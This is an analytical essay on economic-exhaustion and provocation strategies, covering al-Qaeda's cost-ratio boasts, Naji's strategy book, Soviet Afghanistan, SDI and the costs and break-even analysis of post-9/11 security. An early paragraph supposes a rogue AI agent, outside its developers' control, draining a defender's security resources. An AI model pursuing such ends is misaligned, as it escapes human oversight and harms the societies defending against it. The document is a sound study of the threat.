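# Economic exhaustion and provoked overreaction: can a weak attacker, or a rogue AI, turn a rich defender's wealth against it?

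## What does it mean to exhaust a defender economically?

An economic-exhaustion strategy aims to weaken an opponent mainly through what the opponent spends or gives up in response to attacks, and less through the damage the attacks do. Guerrilla armies and terrorist groups have used it against far richer states. Al-Qaeda is the best-known case. In a 2004 videotape, Osama bin Laden boasted that every dollar al-Qaeda spent had cost the United States a million, according to a UPI report at the time.

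A few people with almost no money can cost a rich state billions of dollars, yet rich states rarely run out of money. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) reviewed the empirical research in *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* and found that terrorism has had little or no effect on growth or GDP (an economy's yearly output), except in small countries that suffer a great deal of it. Warbird Forum's reading notes, *Counterinsurgency Warfare*, quote the French officer David Galula, who in 1964 called guerrilla activity "so cheap to carry out and so expensive to suppress" but thought it could not by itself beat a resolute enemy. Either the billions are small relative to a rich economy, or the state runs out of something other than money first.

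The question also arises for a rogue agent, an AI system that pursues its own ends outside the control of its developers and users. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that a well-prepared world with ample AI security resources could withstand even hostile agents of superhuman ability. That argument might not hold if an agent could turn those resources into a burden on their owners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely such a loss of control is, but Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, have already run exercises in which a simulated US National Security Council committee had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

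### A stone through a shop window

Suppose a teenager takes a $5 bus ride to a shop and throws a stone through its window. The glass costs $300 to replace. That $300 is the direct damage, the loss an attack causes before anyone responds.

The shopkeeper is shaken. Over the next month he pays a night watchman $3,000 and loses $1,500 in profit by closing early. He bans all teenagers from the shop and loses $400 because their parents stop coming too. He also spends so many evenings looking at camera footage that he misses a failing freezer, which ruins $100 of stock. The total, $5,000, is the induced cost, meaning everything the defender spends, forgoes or breaks because of its own response to an attack or threat. The cost ratio is the induced cost divided by what the attack cost the attacker, here $5,000 over $5, or 1,000. Neither figure includes the cost of the window itself. Military planners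 often use a narrower measure, the cost-exchange ratio, which is the price of stopping one weapon divided by the price of that weapon. It would leave out the early closing, the lost customers and the freezer.

Whether the teenager is using attrition or provocation depends on his aim. If he plans to keep throwing stones until the shopkeeper sells up, he is using attrition, which means imposing costs until the opponent gives in or can no longer continue. If the grocer across the road sent him, hoping the shopkeeper would do something foolish like banning teenagers, the stone was a provocation, an attack meant to draw a response that harms the responder or helps the attacker.

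An attacker can pursue attrition and provocation at once. In *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006), the political scientists Kydd and Walter judged that the September 11 attacks probably belonged to both strategies, since al-Qaeda may have wanted to make it more damaging for the United States to keep soldiers in Saudi Arabia and also to goad it into a war that would radicalise Muslims. *Do the Means Match the Ends?* separates the two strategies by what the attacker gains: attrition mostly improves a group's bargaining position against the state, while provocation improves its military position, because a backlash against the state brings in recruits and shelter. Economic exhaustion has elements of both, because the attacker wants the defender's costs to mount, as in attrition, and relies on the defender to run up most of them, as in provocation.

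An overreaction is a response that costs more than the harm it could be expected to prevent, judged on what people knew at the time. If the shopkeeper had reason to expect one more broken window that month, spending $5,000 on a watchman to avoid losing $300 was an overreaction. If the police had just warned him that a gang was burning down shops in his street, the watchman was probably worth the money, even if the gang never turned up. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* defines the word a little differently, as a policy that imposes real or perceived social costs without offsetting benefits, and treats it as partly a matter of interpretation. That seems right, since people with the same information will still disagree about what harm to expect. A large induced cost doesn't prove that the defender made a mistake, because it can be sensible to spend far more than the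 attacker did.

### The four parts of induced cost

The shopkeeper's $5,000 has four parts, and a country's bill has the same ones.

One part of the cost is protective spending, which for a state means guards, scanners, intelligence services and sometimes wars. This is the easiest part to find in a budget, though people still disagree about which attack to attribute it to. In *Measuring the Economic Costs of Terrorism*, Enders and Olson put the direct cost of September 11 at about $45.9 billion, counting property, clean-up, lost wages and a statistical value for the lives lost. One institute had reached a total above $100 billion, partly by adding $40 billion of federal emergency money for measures such as airport security, sky marshals and operations in Afghanistan. Enders and Olson doubted that this money should count as a cost of September 11, since it was meant to prevent future attacks.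 Under the definition used here, it is plainly an induced cost.

The early closing is lost activity. After September 11, Enders and Olson report, demand for air travel fell by more than 30% because of the attacks, and then by another 7.4% because the new security checks processed passengers too slowly. The second drop is the clearer example of lost activity, since the queues drove those travellers away. Much lost activity is too small for anyone to add up. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) mentions the frustration of remembering thirty passwords, which ordinary office workers put up with because hackers exist.

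Banning the teenagers itself caused harm, and a state's response to attacks can cause far more. Kydd and Walter recount that the Spanish government responded for years to attacks by the Basque separatist group ETA by repressing the Basque community, which mobilised many Basques against the government even when they did not condone the attacks. Gaibulloev and Sandler find that many counterterrorism policies have backfired in this way or have merely pushed the attacks somewhere else.

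An attack can also take a defender's attention away from other dangers, as when a detective spends a month on a hoax instead of a murder. Budgets don't record this loss, so published cost totals will tend to miss it.

### The exhaustion condition

How much would an attacker have to spend to exhaust a whole country? Call the defender's yearly output Y, and let f be the fraction of it that the defender can bear to lose each year. The attacker spends B a year at a cost ratio of k. The defender's induced costs are then k times B, and the most it can bear is f times Y, so the attacker succeeds only if

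kB ≥ fY, which is the same as B ≥ fY/k.

As an example with invented round figures, suppose the defender produces $30 trillion a year and can bear to lose 5% of it, which is $1.5 trillion. How much the attacker needs then depends only on k.

| Cost ratio (k) | Yearly spending on attacks needed to exhaust the defender (B) |
|---|---|
| 10 | $150 billion |
| 1,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 100,000 | $15 million |
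| 1,000,000 | $1.5 million |

The attacker needs the budget of a major military power in the first row and the price of a nice house in the last. The defender's size matters too. A country with a thousandth of the output, $30 billion, would reach its limit at k = 10 with $150 million of attacks a year. Enders and Olson add that small economies are less diversified and that their governments often can't cushion a shock by cutting interest rates or raising spending. This fits the finding that the measurable damage to GDP appears in small countries.

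The last row is hard to believe, mostly because it requires k to stay that high year after year, and a high ratio for one attack is little evidence that the next will match it. If one attack costs $500,000 and draws a $500 billion response, the ratio is a million. Spread over ten years, that response costs the defender $50 billion a year, or about a sixth of one percent of its output. To reach 5%, the attacker would have to carry out three such attacks every year, and each would have to draw another $500 billion from a defender that had already hired the guards and bought the scanners.

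The ratio is also hard to measure. Lohn notes that cost estimates for offensive cyber operations vary by a factor of a million, a wider range than the whole table covers. Even for a well-documented plot, k depends on whether the attacker's costs include only the plot itself or also training, salaries and earlier failed plots. Counting more of these makes k smaller, sometimes much smaller.

And kB overstates what an economy loses. The watchman spends his wages, and Gaibulloev and Sandler point out that some security spending may even add to measured GDP. The country loses whatever the watchman would otherwise have done with his nights, which can still be worth a lot but is usually worth less than the amount spent.

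### Who sets the cost ratio

The attacker chooses B. It also has some influence over k, since it can pick attacks that frighten people, but k depends heavily on the defender, who decides how many watchmen to hire and how long to keep them. Kydd and Walter argue that the more costs the United States inflicts on itself through counterterrorism programmes of doubtful use, the more likely a strategy of attrition is to work against it. They recommend, among other things, that governments avoid overstating the threat.

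The ratio k can therefore fall as the defender learns. After the second stone, the shopkeeper might buy a $600 steel shutter and let the watchman go, and the third stone would then cost him nothing extra. But attackers also learn, and Enders and Olson cite research showing that when governments hardened military and official buildings, terrorists turned more to civilians. So k may drop for one kind of attack and start high again for a new one. The defender could bring k to zero by ignoring every attack, but the direct damage may then grow.

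### What can run out

The value of f in the example was a guess, and some evidence suggests that a society can bear more than 5% for a long time. Enders and Olson describe a study in which Abadie and Gardeazabal built an artificial Basque region from a weighted mix of other Spanish regions, chosen to match the real one before the terrorism began. Between 1976 and 1996, the artificial region's output per head was about 10% higher than the real region's. Not all of that gap is induced cost, but two decades of losses on that scale did not bankrupt the Basque region or win ETA an independent state.

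A rich state will probably run out of money last, since it can tax and borrow. Its stocks of equipment can run out much sooner. Suppose a country holds 500 interceptor missiles and its factories make 10 more each month. An attacker who sends 100 cheap drones a month, each of which takes one interceptor to stop, will use up the stock in less than six months. The expense may barely affect the state's budget, but no amount of money will replace the missiles within a week.

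Skilled attention is limited in much the same way. If twenty investigators can each check five alarms a week and 300 alarms come in, 200 go unchecked, and training more investigators may take years. For equipment and attention, the useful comparison is between how fast attacks use them up and how fast the defender can replace them, and national output matters little.

Political will is the least tangible of these and perhaps the one that gives out most often. Kydd and Walter argue that the success of attrition depends on how much the state cares about the issue, how free it is to retaliate and how much loss it will tolerate. They suspect that democracies tolerate less, because frightened voters demand an end to the attacks. After a bombing killed 241 people at a Marine barracks in Lebanon in 1983, the United States could easily have afforded to stay, but it left, they argue, because it had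 only a marginal interest in the country. After September 11, with far more at stake, it went to war in Afghanistan and Iraq.

So f can vary within the same country, depending on what the attacker is asking for. For a commitment that few voters care about, f might be 0.001%, which lowers the threshold in the worked example from $1.5 trillion to $300 million. Even at a cost ratio of 10, an attacker with $30 million a year could reach it.

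## Who has tried to bleed a richer opponent, and on what theory?

Bin Laden made his million-to-one boast in a video address to the American people on 29 October 2004, days before a presidential election. In ABC News' *Full Transcript of Bin Laden Video* (2004), he credits the arithmetic to a British diplomat and others who had lectured at the Royal Institute of International Affairs. They estimated that al-Qaeda had spent $500,000 on September 11 and that the United States had lost at least $500 billion "in the incident and its aftermath". That total includes both direct damage and induced cost, but subtracting the $45.9 billion that Enders and Olson put on the attacks themselves still leaves a cost ratio of about 900,000.

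Bin Laden also claimed that the US government was easy to bait. Al-Qaeda only had to send two fighters somewhere far to the east with its name on a piece of cloth, he said, and American generals would race there and run up losses. He said the plan had worked before. He had fought beside the mujahideen, the Afghan guerrillas who resisted the Soviet army in the 1980s, and claimed that they had bled the Soviet Union for ten years until it went bankrupt and withdrew. He admitted that al-Qaeda couldn't take all the credit for America's losses, because the White House had helped by opening new war fronts that enriched arms, oil and reconstruction companies. The accusation is crude, but he had noticed that the defender's own choices largely determine the ratio of its costs to the attacker's.

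It is less clear that bin Laden had planned any of this. In the address he listed the economic losses among the results of the attacks, which he said had exceeded all expectations. As his reasons, he gave punishing and deterring the United States, and he cited the demolished towers of Lebanon in 1982. Nelly Lahoud, who studied some 6,000 pages of the papers that US Navy SEALs took from his house in 2011, said in CBS News' *Exposing al Qaeda's Secrets* that al-Qaeda had expected a limited airstrike, not a war. Bin Laden thought that Americans would then protest in the streets, as they had over Vietnam, and press their government to leave Muslim-majority countries.

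That was a theory of attrition, and bin Laden had held it for years. According to Bergen (2010), he cited the American withdrawals from Beirut, Somalia and Vietnam as evidence of weakness. He seems to have kept to the theory afterwards. The Cato Institute reports that he later decided that the United States had not lost enough soldiers (he put the figure at about five thousand) for the public to force a withdrawal, and that al-Qaeda should concentrate on "large" operations. So the story that he lured a superpower into a ruinous war looks at least partly like one he adopted after the war had started.

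### Guards in the wrong places

A fuller version of the theory appeared in the same year in *The Management of Savagery*, a strategy book published under the pseudonym Abu Bakr Naji. *Stealing Al-Qa'ida's Playbook* (Brachman and McCants, 2006) summarises the book, which McCants translated into English. Naji wanted a superpower to invade the Middle East. He thought that the United States ruled the region through client governments and a media image of invincibility, and that an invasion would damage both. Muslims would be angry at the invader and its allied governments, and impressed by whoever was fighting back. The longer the war went on, the less invincible the superpower would look and the more its army and economy would suffer, until unrest at home defeated it. Naji didn't expect to win on the battlefield, and he quoted the historian Paul Kennedy on how overextended powers decline.

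Brachman and McCants thought the book summed up what al-Qaeda's leaders had believed since the late 1990s. This fits poorly with Lahoud's reading of the papers. Perhaps the leaders wanted Americans to fight them in the region but were surprised by the size of the war.

Naji had a separate plan for weakening local governments, in which money matters less. Fighters would attack tourist sites and oil facilities so that the government would move its security forces there from remote districts. To see how this might work, suppose a country has 10,000 trained guards and 300 beach hotels, and someone bombs one of the hotels. Nobody knows which hotel is next, so the government posts 20 guards at each. That takes 6,000 guards, although the attacker only had to reach one building. The government may be able to afford the wages easily, but remote districts have now lost most of their police. Naji wanted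 jihadists to move into those districts, provide basic services and take over.

The same reasoning applies to foreign enemies once jihadists hold territory. McCants (2015), in *How the Islamic State's Favorite Strategy Book Explains Recent Terrorist Attacks*, writes that Naji recommended attacking these enemies in their own countries to make them spread out their forces, leaving fewer to use against the new jihadist state. He adds that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State both revere Naji's book, although they hate each other.

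Naji also worried that economic attacks could backfire. In the 1990s an Egyptian group attacked the tourist industry and explained itself badly, which let the government present the attack as an assault on the nation's economy. By Naji's account, this devastated the jihadist movement in Egypt. People who lose their jobs because of an attack may blame the attacker, which is a serious problem for a group that needs their support. This matters less when the economy belongs to a distant enemy.

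### A plot that could fail and still succeed

In October 2010, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, known as AQAP, put two parcel bombs addressed to synagogues in Chicago on freight planes. Officials intercepted them in Dubai and Britain. The next month, the group called the operation a success in its English-language magazine and said it had cost $4,200 and taken three months of work.

According to the Taipei Times, AQAP said it had set two tests for the plot. The parcels had to pass through the latest security equipment, and the fear they caused had to make Western countries spend billions on new procedures. Neither test required an explosion, and the group wrote, "We do not mind at all in this stage if they are intercepted." It called the gap between its costs and the West's "leverage". It promised more small, frequent attacks and said it no longer needed to "strike big", which was roughly the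 opposite of what bin Laden was urging from hiding.

There are reasons to discount this. A group whose bombs did not go off would naturally define success to include the result it got. The billions were also a forecast. By then, countries had clamped down on air freight, and several had banned cargo or flights from Yemen.

But suppose the forecast was right and each such plot cost the West $1 billion. The cost ratio would be about 240,000. Even if that ratio never fell, it would take 1,500 plots a year, or about four a day, to reach the $1.5 trillion that the imaginary country in the last section could bear to lose annually.

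The plan complicates some standard advice, which is to harden likely targets. Kydd and Walter recommend this because a group can't inflict losses if governments prevent most of its attacks, but AQAP was counting on the expense of hardening to inflict those losses. Whether a government should harden targets anyway depends on what the new measures cost and how much harm they would prevent, neither of which can be judged from the group's delight at an interception.

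### Who the attack is meant to persuade

Kydd and Walter argue that a weak group's attack can change a government's policy because the attack conveys information. Any group can issue threats, so threats alone persuade nobody. If al-Qaeda had warned on September 10 that it would kill 3,000 Americans unless US forces left Saudi Arabia, they write, the warning might have caused some concern, but nothing like the effect of the attacks. Violence works as a costly signal, an action that a bluffer would be unwilling to take. Attackers using attrition direct such signals at a different audience than those using provocation.

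| | Attrition | Provocation |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | The enemy government | The people the group claims to fight for |
| What the group wants them to believe | It can impose heavy costs and will keep doing so | The enemy government is brutal and can't be trusted |
| What it wants the enemy to do | Give way or leave | Hit back indiscriminately |

In a campaign of attrition, the government weighs the value of a policy against the losses future attacks will cause if it keeps the policy. It knows roughly what the policy is worth but has to guess at the losses, and each new attack raises its guess. Once the expected losses exceed the policy's value, the government does better to give way.

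The three conditions for attrition mentioned earlier affect this calculation. The state's interest in the issue determines how much the policy is worth to it. Kydd and Walter argue that Israel left southern Lebanon in 2000 because the losses from occupying it had come to outweigh the value of a buffer zone, but they think Israel is unlikely to leave East Jerusalem. Limits on the state's retaliation let the group hold out for longer. Israel has the military means to expel the Palestinians, but doing so would destroy the Western support it depends on. A scattered group like al-Qaeda is similarly protected because it is hard to find. Attackers judge the state's tolerance for losses partly from its past behaviour. Kydd and Walter say that the withdrawal from Lebanon convinced Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist group, that Israeli resolve was weakening, and encouraged it to begin an uprising four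 months later. A concession that seems minor can therefore lead to more attacks over other issues.

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) used attrition with an unusually economic aim. Kydd and Walter write that its leaders believed bombing London would persuade Britain to give up Northern Ireland. In April 1992 and April 1993, the IRA set off very large bombs in the City of London, the financial district. After the first, reinsurers (the firms that insure insurance companies) withdrew their cover for terrorist damage, and insurers warned the owners of commercial buildings that they would have to do the same. The bomb therefore threatened the finances of owners whose buildings it hadn't damaged. The government responded by backing Pool Re, a mutual fund that insurers pay into and that can draw on the Treasury if its money runs out. Owners could then buy cover again at a known price. Northern Ireland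 is still part of the United Kingdom.

Provocation depends on moderates who dislike the government but don't want to fight it, and who are unsure how much it cares about them. If the government punishes a whole town when it could have arrested the attackers, they learn that it cares little about them, and some join the group. Kydd and Walter conclude that the best target for provocation is a government capable of "middling levels of brutality". A government willing to commit genocide would destroy the group's constituency, and one that strictly respects human rights can't be provoked, though it may still be a good target for attrition.

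A group that pursues both strategies needs the same enemy to invade and to leave. Naji wanted a superpower to invade, but he also recommended attacks to make foreign powers "pay the price" for striking jihadist territory, so that they would hesitate to do it again. Wanting both outcomes makes it easy to declare victory. In an al-Qaeda audiotape from September 2004, quoted in MERIP's *The Fateful Choice* (2011), the speaker said that the Americans would bleed to death if they stayed in Iraq and Afghanistan and lose everything if they left. He left out the option of a narrower response. To counter provocation, Kydd and Walter recommend finding the attackers and their immediate backers and harming as few other people as possible.

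The two strategies fit together best in sequence. The group first provokes an invasion and then bleeds the invader. For this to work, the group has to survive the invasion, and the war has to become expensive enough to force a withdrawal. Bin Laden and Naji both thought Afghanistan in the 1980s had shown this could be done to a superpower.

### What Afghanistan cost the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 to save a Marxist government close to collapse, and it hoped to withdraw most of its troops within a couple of years. The CIA's *The Costs of Soviet Involvement in Afghanistan* (1987) estimated that the war had cost about 15 billion rubles by the end of 1986, including 3 billion that the same forces would have cost in peacetime. Yearly spending rose from 1.5 billion rubles (1.5% of the defence budget) in 1980 to 2.7 billion (about 2.5%) in 1985. The CIA thought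 its total was probably too high, because it had assumed the loss of 750 aircraft when the lower estimates were around 320. It judged that the war had not been a substantial drain on the Soviet economy.

The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent about 14% of its output on defence in the mid-1980s. A later intelligence estimate, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says*, was 15% to 17%. At 2.5% of defence spending, the war cost the Soviet Union roughly 0.4% of its output a year (0.35% using the 14% estimate, and a little over 0.4% using 17%).

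The CIA may have greatly overestimated the size of the Soviet economy. Trachtenberg's *Soviet Economic Performance* quotes the US senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan complaining that economists had thought it about three times as large as it turned out to be. If Moynihan was right and the estimate of the war's cost was sound, the war's share of the economy rises to a little over 1%. The Basque region lost a much larger share without collapsing.

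The timing also counts against the claim that the Afghan war bankrupted the Soviet Union. In *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy*, the economic historian Mark Harrison (2002) shows that Soviet output kept growing slowly through most of the 1980s. Incomes peaked in 1989, the year the last troops left Afghanistan, and then fell by a third in four years. He was unconvinced by the evidence that defence spending as a whole had slowed growth, and the Afghan war was only about a fortieth of that spending.

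His own explanation concerns coercion. Soviet managers and workers had reasons to do little and steal a lot, so the state paid for inspectors, rewards and punishments to keep them productive. This could stay stable for decades, as long as the state could bear the cost and people believed its threats. If the costs rose and people stopped believing the threats, compliance could collapse quickly, and Harrison thinks a wave of strikes in 1989 set this off. A visible defeat in Afghanistan may already have made the state look weaker, but that would not support bin Laden's claim, which was about money rather than reputation.

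He was right that the Soviets left. In February 1987 the CIA took the rising cost of the war as a sign that Moscow would bear whatever burden was necessary, but two years later Soviet troops had gone. The pressure to leave was mostly political. About a third of the 30,000 to 35,000 Soviet casualties up to 1986 were deaths, the war was obstructing better relations with China, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had called it a "bleeding wound". The CIA's *Soviet Afghan Policy Since January 1987* describes a leadership increasingly anxious to get out, but not if that meant its ally's collapse. The CIA's *At Cold War's End* includes a forecast that ending the war would make Gorbachev more popular at home.

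So the precedent supports a more modest theory than bin Laden's. A superpower gave up a foreign commitment that was costing it perhaps 0.4% of its output a year, which fits the earlier point that f can be tiny when a state doesn't care enough about what it is defending. This is poor evidence that the same method can ruin the superpower itself. The mujahideen also received weapons and money from abroad, much of it from the United States, which was much richer than the Soviet Union.

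### When the richer side does the bleeding

A rich state can try to exhaust a poorer one, and it doesn't need anything like a ratio of a million. Suppose the attacker produces A a year and the defender produces Y. If the attacker spends B and the defender's induced cost is kB, the attacker has given up B/A of its output and the defender kB/Y. The defender loses the larger share whenever

k > Y/A.

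If the attacker's economy is twice as large, any ratio above one half is enough. The Cold War arms race was roughly like this. The CIA estimated that Soviet military programmes would have cost $235 billion at American prices in 1983, when the United States spent $204 billion. The burden was 14% of Soviet output but only 7% of American output. Strategists say a state is following a cost-imposing strategy when it deliberately competes in areas where its rival will have to strain to keep up.

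The most famous supposed example is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", a research programme on shooting down nuclear missiles that President Reagan announced in March 1983. On one view, Soviet leaders gave in because it confronted them with a technological race their economy could not sustain. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, always felt that it had played some part in the Soviet collapse, according to the introduction to his *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

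In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig tested this view against Soviet documents, mainly the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry. In July 1985, in an apparent response to SDI, the Soviet leadership approved two enormous research packages on missile defence and space weapons, including some projects that closely imitated the American plans. Podvig found that most of the projects already existed, and that the defence industry had bundled them together with ordinary satellites and the Mir space station because an answer to SDI was easier to get funded. Many never got beyond paper, and he thinks it unlikely that the whole effort put any measurable stress on the economy.

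Soviet engineers, meanwhile, had been studying whether the American system could do what Reagan hoped. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. By 1987 the leadership had switched to a cheaper plan based on missiles that would be harder to shoot down and weapons that could attack the defending satellites. Most of this used proven technology, and the missile measures were largely contingency plans that Moscow never had to carry out.

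Podvig accepts that Soviet leaders were extremely worried about what military spending was doing to the economy, so the prospect of another arms race might still have frightened them even if the actual cost stayed small. But he found no sign that they ever considered trading away missiles for limits on SDI, and moving resources to civilian use became a prominent topic only around 1988, after they had made the main decisions. Kataev's papers can't show what Gorbachev privately feared, but they make it hard to maintain that SDI drained the Soviet Union.

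The programme may even have harmed the United States. Podvig argues that it hindered arms reduction and strengthened those in Moscow who wanted to keep building weapons. One Soviet countermeasure was a gliding warhead meant to evade missile defences. The Soviet Union tested it twice in 1990, and Russia tested it again in 2004, presenting it as part of its response to a newer American missile defence.

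## What did the response to September 11 cost, and did it exhaust the United States?

The US federal government spent or committed about $8 trillion in response to September 11, according to *The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026) by the Costs of War Project, a group of scholars based at Brown University. In *The U.S. Budgetary Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2021), the project's co-founder Neta Crawford calculated that the government had already spent or requested about $5.8 trillion. About $1.1 trillion of that was for homeland security. Most of the other $4.7 trillion paid for the wars and for interest on the money borrowed to fight them. The last $2.2 trillion of the $8 trillion is a forecast of the cost of veterans' medical care and disability benefits over the coming decades.

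The estimate excludes humanitarian and development aid to Afghanistan and Iraq, according to CBS News. It also covers only the federal budget, so it omits spending by other countries and by American states, companies and travellers. The largest omission is the harm to people in the war zones. The Costs of War Project estimates that the violence killed between 905,000 and 940,000 people, more than 400,000 of them civilians, and that another 3.6 to 3.8 million died indirectly, from causes such as disease and malnutrition.

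### Sixteen million to one

If September 11 cost al-Qaeda $500,000, as bin Laden said, then an $8 trillion response cost 16 million times as much, sixteen times the ratio he boasted of in 2004. But the ratio depends heavily on which costs it includes. The last column of this table instead uses an invented figure of $50 million, to cover al-Qaeda's wider costs as well as the plot.

| What counts as the response | Total | Ratio if the attack cost $500,000 | Ratio if it cost $50 million |
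|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the Costs of War estimate | $8 trillion | 16 million | 160,000 |
| The same without future veterans' care | $5.8 trillion | 11.6 million | 116,000 |
| Homeland security only | $1.1 trillion | 2.2 million | 22,000 |

All of these ratios are enormous, but the largest is more than 700 times the smallest. None of them measures how much more the United States would have spent for each additional dollar al-Qaeda spent.

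One reason is the Iraq war. Saddam Hussein's government did not carry out the attacks, which were planned in Afghanistan, and the United States could have gone after al-Qaeda without invading Iraq. The war probably wouldn't have happened without September 11, so it can fairly be called an induced cost. But it also depended on a particular president, an old enemy and a frightened public, and al-Qaeda couldn't count on that combination happening again. When its Yemeni branch put bombs on freight planes in 2010, Western countries restricted air cargo but did not invade any country in response.

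Some of the money also bought things unrelated to the attacks. A customs officer who looks for bombs will find drugs too, and some of the soldiers would have drawn a salary in peacetime. Counting interest makes a war paid for with borrowed money look more expensive than the same war paid for at once with higher taxes. Suppose a government borrows $100 to buy ammunition and repays $104 a year later. Taxpayers have to find the full $104, but the ammunition used up only $100 worth of goods, and the other $4 is what the lender charged for waiting.

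The forecast cost of caring for veterans is also uncertain, and could easily be wrong by a trillion dollars in either direction given how much it has already changed. Projections of that cost up to 2050 doubled between the early 2010s and 2021, partly because veterans' disability rates turned out to be extraordinarily high and partly because the government did more to tell them what they could claim.

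### What would the security spending have had to prevent?

The money might still have prevented even larger losses. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) tried to work out whether it had. They counted only the increase in domestic security costs over the decade after the attacks, not the cost of the wars.

| Added cost of domestic security, 2001–2011 | Billions of 2010 dollars |
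|---|---|
| Federal homeland security | 360 |
| Federal intelligence | 110 |
| State and local government | 110 |
| Private companies | 110 |
| Total direct spending | 690 |
| Passenger delays from airport screening | 100 |
| Terrorism insurance premiums | 40 |
| Extra road deaths among people avoiding airport delays | 32 |
| Lost output and losses to consumers | 245 |
| Total opportunity costs | 417 |

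The two totals add up to about $1.1 trillion. This matches the homeland security part of the Costs of War estimate only by coincidence, because that figure covers twice as many years but leaves out costs to companies and passengers. Mueller and Stewart also listed costs they did not try to price, including crime that became easier because the FBI and police were preoccupied with terrorism, and damage from Hurricane Katrina in 2005 that the Department of Homeland Security might have reduced if it had paid more attention to storms.

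They then used break-even analysis to work out how many attacks a security measure would have to prevent to be worth its cost. For the shopkeeper from earlier, the watchman costs $3,000 a month and a broken window costs $300. If the watchman stops half of the teenagers who come to throw stones, he saves $150 per teenager on average, so he is worth his cost only if at least 20 come each month.

For a country, let C be the yearly cost of the extra security, L the loss from one successful attack and r the share of the risk that the extra security removes. The security breaks even when the number of attacks a year, N, satisfies

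N = C / (L × r).

Mueller and Stewart set C at $75 billion, the increase in yearly government security spending by 2009. That included $50 billion for federal homeland security, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for states and local governments. They left out private spending and all opportunity costs, which makes the security look better value than it was.

They had no good data for r, so they made an assumption that favoured the government. They supposed that the measures in place before September 11, together with a more watchful public, would remove 50% of the risk, and that the new spending would remove another 45 percentage points, stopping 95% of attacks in total. They thought this was generous to the new spending because the cheapest and most effective precautions usually come first.

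With L at $100 million, the sum is

$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year,

or more than four a day. They considered $100 million a high estimate for a small attack, roughly what a car bomb might have done in New York's Times Square in 2010 if it had gone off. Larger attacks lower the number.

| Loss from each attack | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
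| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $5 billion (more than the London bombings of 2005) | 33 a year |
| $200 billion (September 11) | about 1 a year |
| $5 trillion (a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal) | 1 every 30 years |

The $200 billion figure for September 11 includes indirect losses. If only the direct damage is counted, which Enders and Olson put at $45.9 billion, the spending would need between three and four such attacks a year to break even.

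Mueller and Stewart describe the 1,667 as attacks that the new spending would have to prevent, which isn't quite what their formula implies. The new spending removes 45% of the risk, so it stops 750 of the 1,667 attacks, which at $100 million each comes to $75 billion. The older measures and the watchful public stop about 833 more, leaving 83 attacks a year that still succeed.

This makes their conclusion slightly less dramatic but just as damaging to the government's case. The new measures would have needed to prevent 750 attacks a year, about two a day, even if they had worked perfectly and nothing else had stopped anyone.

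### Attacks that never happened

Nobody can count the attacks that security prevented, because a man who gives up on bombing an airport after seeing the guards leaves no record. Mueller and Stewart accept that less security might mean more terrorism. But they calculate that security measures would have to be preventing more than 3,000 deaths a year for terrorism without them to approach the level of risk that regulators usually treat as unacceptable. They think all the plots uncovered in the United States after September 11 would have killed far fewer people even if every one had succeeded.

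The 83 attacks that would still succeed are another reason to doubt that security was preventing hundreds. If it was stopping 95% of a very large number of attacks, a $100 million attack should have succeeded every four or five days, and nothing like that happened. Security seems unlikely to have been much better than 95%, because passengers and crew, not scanners, stopped the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009, and a street vendor noticed the car in Times Square.

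A stronger version of this objection is that Mueller and Stewart left out the hunt for al-Qaeda abroad. Their evidence that terrorists were few and clumsy comes mostly from years when that hunt was under way, and the $75 billion doesn't include its cost. If the hunt kept capable attackers away, domestic security might have had much more to do without it. This doesn't justify the domestic spending as it actually was, but it means that a country that ignores its enemies overseas can't assume Mueller and Stewart's numbers apply to it.

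Very large attacks are harder to dismiss. If a nuclear explosion in Manhattan would otherwise happen once in 30 years, cutting that risk by 45% would have justified the new spending. If the yearly chance were 1%, the same reduction would be worth $22.5 billion, less than a third of the cost. Mueller and Stewart answer that people who fear a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing one. This seems right about most of the $75 billion, since checking passengers' shoes does nothing about a bomb in a shipping container. It is less convincing about intelligence work, which might uncover nuclear plots as well as conventional ones.

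The defender's own reaction can add to the harm an attack does. If a second September 11 would have led to another $8 trillion response, the spending would break even if it prevented one such attack every 48 years. So the more a government expects to overreact, the more it should spend to avoid being attacked. Mueller and Stewart consider a similar case, in which an attack sets off another war like the one in Iraq, and point out that restraining the reaction would make more sense than spending tens of billions of dollars a year on protection.

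The best defence of the officials is that they expected many more attacks. After September 11, intelligence agencies estimated that there might be 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives in the United States. Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, later said that he and every other security expert had expected dozens of similar attacks over many years. Given those beliefs, the new spending was a bargain, because preventing a single $200 billion attack a year would have justified it. So much of the early spending was probably not an overreaction.

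The later spending is harder to defend. By 2005, after years of searching, the FBI and other agencies reported that they couldn't find a true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the country. Yet yearly federal spending on homeland security rose from about $20 billion in 2001 to $75 billion in 2009. Mueller and Stewart looked for an official estimate of how likely an attack was and found only words such as "high" and "imminent". When airports began installing full-body scanners in 2010, at a cost of $1.2 billion a year, Congress's auditors called a cost-benefit study important, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that anyone had done one.

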